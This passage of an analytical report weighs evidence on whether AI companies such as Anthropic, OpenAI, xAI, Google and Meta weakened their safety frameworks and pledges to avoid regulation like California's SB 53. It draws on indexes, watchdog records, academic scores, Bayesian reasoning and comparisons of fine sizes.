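| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | Not named |

Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, and the institute has added indicators since 2025, so small differences mean little. But Anthropic also received the best grade for its framework, three months after deleting the pause commitment. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

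The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator in the index rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel OpenAI subpoenaed over SB 53. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

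These leanings probably affected how harshly the panel graded the companies. They matter less for the finding that pause pledges changed, because anyone can compare the published texts. Grades for internal practice are harder to check, because the institute relied mainly on public information and had to assume the companies' official reports were truthful.

### How Watchtower records changes

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group compares a company's new wording or conduct with what the company promised earlier, and sometimes asks for an explanation, as it did about Google's Deep Think update. Gallagher sorts the recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules.

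This method can catch unannounced edits. In March 2025, the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its website, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company still intended to honour them. If he was right, the deletion did not change Anthropic's policy.

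In all of Gallagher's cases, a company weakened or dropped a commitment, so they do not show how often companies kept or tightened their rules. Earlier, the Midas Project (2025) assessed all sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments and reported that most had not fulfilled every part of their promise.

The Midas Project is also a campaign group. It lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its aims, and it made the SB 53 allegation against OpenAI that Fortune (2026) reported. Its records are therefore more useful for showing that a change happened than for judging how serious or typical the change was.

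### Academic scores for promises and frameworks

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the first signatories made in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company received a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

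A company that kept a commitment may still have scored low because it did not say so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect those weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The higher figure cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 per cent the average cannot exceed 20.8 per cent. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that produce neither received full marks.

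Other researchers have focused on the quality of safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators that governments and others could use to grade them. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, used their own criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, where Anthropic came first with 34 per cent. They assessed how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them, and gave lower marks to wording such as "may consider" than to firm promises.

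A framework that combined the best provision from each company would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made much stronger promises by copying one another. But the researchers scored only what the documents contained, and did not check whether the measures were well designed or carried out. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators in its own assessment of frameworks, so the two results are not fully independent.

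SaferAI's researchers also compared successive versions of two frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version defined one danger level partly by whether a model could substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The September version referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety cases, but now wrote that it might do so if necessary.

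If this was Google's legal framework when SB 53 took effect, all three edits made a violation harder to prove. The edits could also reflect a reorganisation or a better understanding of the tests. SaferAI's researchers concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening when a company does not explain its edits.

All of these studies measure commitments or performance, and none of them measures motive.

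### What would count as evidence of motive

An observation supports the charge of avoidance only if it is more likely when a company wants to avoid regulation than when it does not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the motive was regulatory ÷ probability if it was not)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer sees a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company is trying to avoid regulation. The observer then learns that the company changed its policy in the six months before a law took effect. If 80 per cent of companies avoiding regulation would do this, and so would 50 per cent of the others, the odds become 0.25 × 80/50 = 0.4, and the probability rises only to about 29 per cent. Suppose the observer instead learns of an internal memo that recommends deleting a promise so that the state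 cannot enforce it. If such a memo would surface in 30 per cent of cases of avoidance and 1 per cent of other cases, the odds become 0.25 × 30/1 = 7.5, and the probability rises to about 88 per cent.

The timing of a policy change is weak evidence that it was meant to avoid regulation. Anthropic lists five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and February 2026, and four more had followed by that July. For most of that period, legislators somewhere were debating an AI law or preparing to enforce one. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but also in the same week that it rejected a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, covered both of that week's events. The dates alone would support a connection with either SB 53 or the Pentagon's demand.

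The timing of xAI's policy change is easier to explain by a product it had already released than by a law. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them, as SaferAI's researchers point out. No American law required xAI to follow either version.

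Companies' stated reasons are the most common evidence, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would seldom admit it. A stated reason is more credible if it embarrasses the company or if someone had predicted that the same cause would lead to the change. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", an awkward admission for a company known for caution. In July 2024, six months before SB 53 reached the legislature, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. According to Gallagher's summary, they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

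Few of the companies' internal documents are public. The closest available substitute is Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which the company circulated confidentially. In June, Anthropic had published a proposal that was more protective of state laws, and in which it wrote that courts should interpret any federal override narrowly. Comparing what a company publishes with what it gives legislators in private provides better evidence of its priorities than either text alone, though Dario Amodei said he had not read the draft. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make more documents public.

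Another sign that a company meant to avoid regulation is an edit that reduces its legal duties without changing what it does. If its testing and safeguards stay the same, new science or a new product cannot explain the edit, so a legal purpose is more likely. The separate compliance documents come closest to this pattern. Anthropic, for example, wrote that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years. This pattern is evidence that a company wanted to limit its liability, but not that it wanted to be less careful.

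Anthropic may also have changed its policy for an unflattering reason unrelated to regulation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If she is right, the old policy was partly advertising, and dropping it is little evidence about whether Anthropic was responding to SB 53.

### The tests applied

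The last column of the table below is a judgement about how well the evidence supports the claim that a company acted at least partly to reduce what regulators could require or enforce.

| Shift | Stated reason | Effect on legal duties and practice | Main rival explanation | Evidence of a regulatory motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal documents at Anthropic and OpenAI | Legal minimums differ from best practice | Fewer enforceable promises; little known change in practice | Routine legal drafting | Moderate, for limiting liability |
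| xAI's removal of numerical limits | Unclear | Fewer enforceable promises; effect on practice unknown | Rewriting for the EU code | Some |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment | Competition, unclear tests, lack of government action | Duties under SB 53 barely changed; Anthropic later paused anyway | Competition | Weak |
| Competitor clauses | Careless rivals raise the overall risk | A possible defence in court; OpenAI has apparently not used its clause | Competition | Weak |
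| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | It did not fit the company's criteria | No US legal duty at the time; persuasion no longer delayed releases | Difficulty of measurement | Weak |
| OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex | Ambiguous wording | A defence under SB 53; release without the disputed safeguard | Speed of release | Some |
| Other narrow readings, 2025–26 | The rule did not cover that release | Mostly before SB 53 applied; late or missing reports, or a missed limit | Speed of release | Weak |
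| Claude models below SB 53's compute threshold | More efficient training | Fewer duties for each model; system cards continued | Lower costs | Weak |
| Meta's refusal to sign the EU code | Legal uncertainty and demands beyond the AI Act | Fewer specific commitments; the Act still applies | Cost of compliance | Strong, and openly stated |
| Meta's withholding of models from the EU | Unpredictable regulation | Fewer EU duties; European developers lost access | Lobbying | Strong, mainly over data protection |
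| Voluntary pledges at the White House | A first step | No duties removed; some new practices | Government pressure | Weak |
| OpenAI's child-safety measures | Safety of teenagers | No duties removed; new safeguards | The Raine family's lawsuit | Weak |
| OpenAI's 2025 requests to override state laws | Competition with China | State duties would have disappeared | Cost of differing state rules | Strong, and openly stated |
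| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Policymakers wanted legislative wording | Some state duties removed, some federal ones added | Compromise with Congress | Some |

The evidence is strongest where a company told regulators or legislators which rules it did not want. It is much weaker where critics suspect a motive that the company has not stated. This is partly because hidden motives leave few traces, so "weak" means that nobody has shown a regulatory motive, though there may have been one.

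In the disputes of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all read their own promises narrowly when no American law could penalise them for breaking those promises. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that SB 53 is not needed to explain why OpenAI did something similar in February 2026, though the law may have influenced how the company defended itself afterwards. A weaker comparison is that Google appears to have kept a single framework under the same law, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote two by choice.

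### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about eight minutes of the company's revenue.

If a court counted each day of a breach as a separate violation, a breach that lasted the whole quarter could cost Anthropic $92 million. That is still only about half a per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

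Whether a fine deters a company that can afford it depends on what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Anthropic earned about $185 million a day. If delaying a release by one day to finish a safeguard cost it 1 per cent of that, or $1.85 million, the delay would cost more than the fine, and a company whose only reason to comply was the fine would release the model before the safeguard was finished.

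Besides the fine, a violation could bring further litigation and make internal documents public. Anthropic's shareholders would hardly care about a $1 million fine, but they might care about a finding that the company had broken its own safety rules. Customers might also leave, and losing 0.01 per cent of its quarterly revenue would cost Anthropic $1.7 million, which is more than the fine.

Companies that avoid the rule also face some of these drawbacks. Anthropic drew a lot of criticism for deleting its pause commitment, although doing so broke no law.

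### Whether small fines weaken the charge of avoidance

The small size of SB 53's fines counts against the idea that fear of them explains the shifts with the biggest downsides for companies. It would be irrational for a company to train weaker models, or to give up a famous promise and suffer the bad publicity, just to save $1 million. If Anthropic had seen the fine as just another business cost, it could have put its pause commitment into its legal framework, broken it when the time came and paid the fine.

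Rewording a document is much cheaper. Avoidance pays whenever

reduction in the chance of a violation × (fine + other costs) > cost of avoidance

A small fine hardly weakens the charge that companies drafted their compliance frameworks to limit liability. If, for example, new wording costs $100,000 in lawyers' time and reduces the chance of a violation carrying a $1 million fine from 40 to 10 per cent, the expected saving is 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000, which is more than the wording costs. If a violation would also bring $50 million in legal fees and lost business, the expected saving rises to 0.3 × $51 million = $15.3 million.

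Gallagher can therefore be right both that the fine deters very little and that Anthropic made its compliance framework easy to pass, because cautious drafting takes much less effort than keeping a demanding promise. This is bad for the law, because the penalty is large enough to encourage vague wording but too small to stop a company from breaking a clear rule that stands in the way of a valuable release.

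Maximum fines are much larger in Europe. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year, so the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $2 billion, 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. If fines lead companies to avoid regulation, the clearest cases should be in Europe. Meta's refusal to sign the code and its withholding of models fit that prediction. When Meta began withholding models, the main issue was European data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover. But these are two decisions by one company, and Meta also had other reasons to press for looser European rules.
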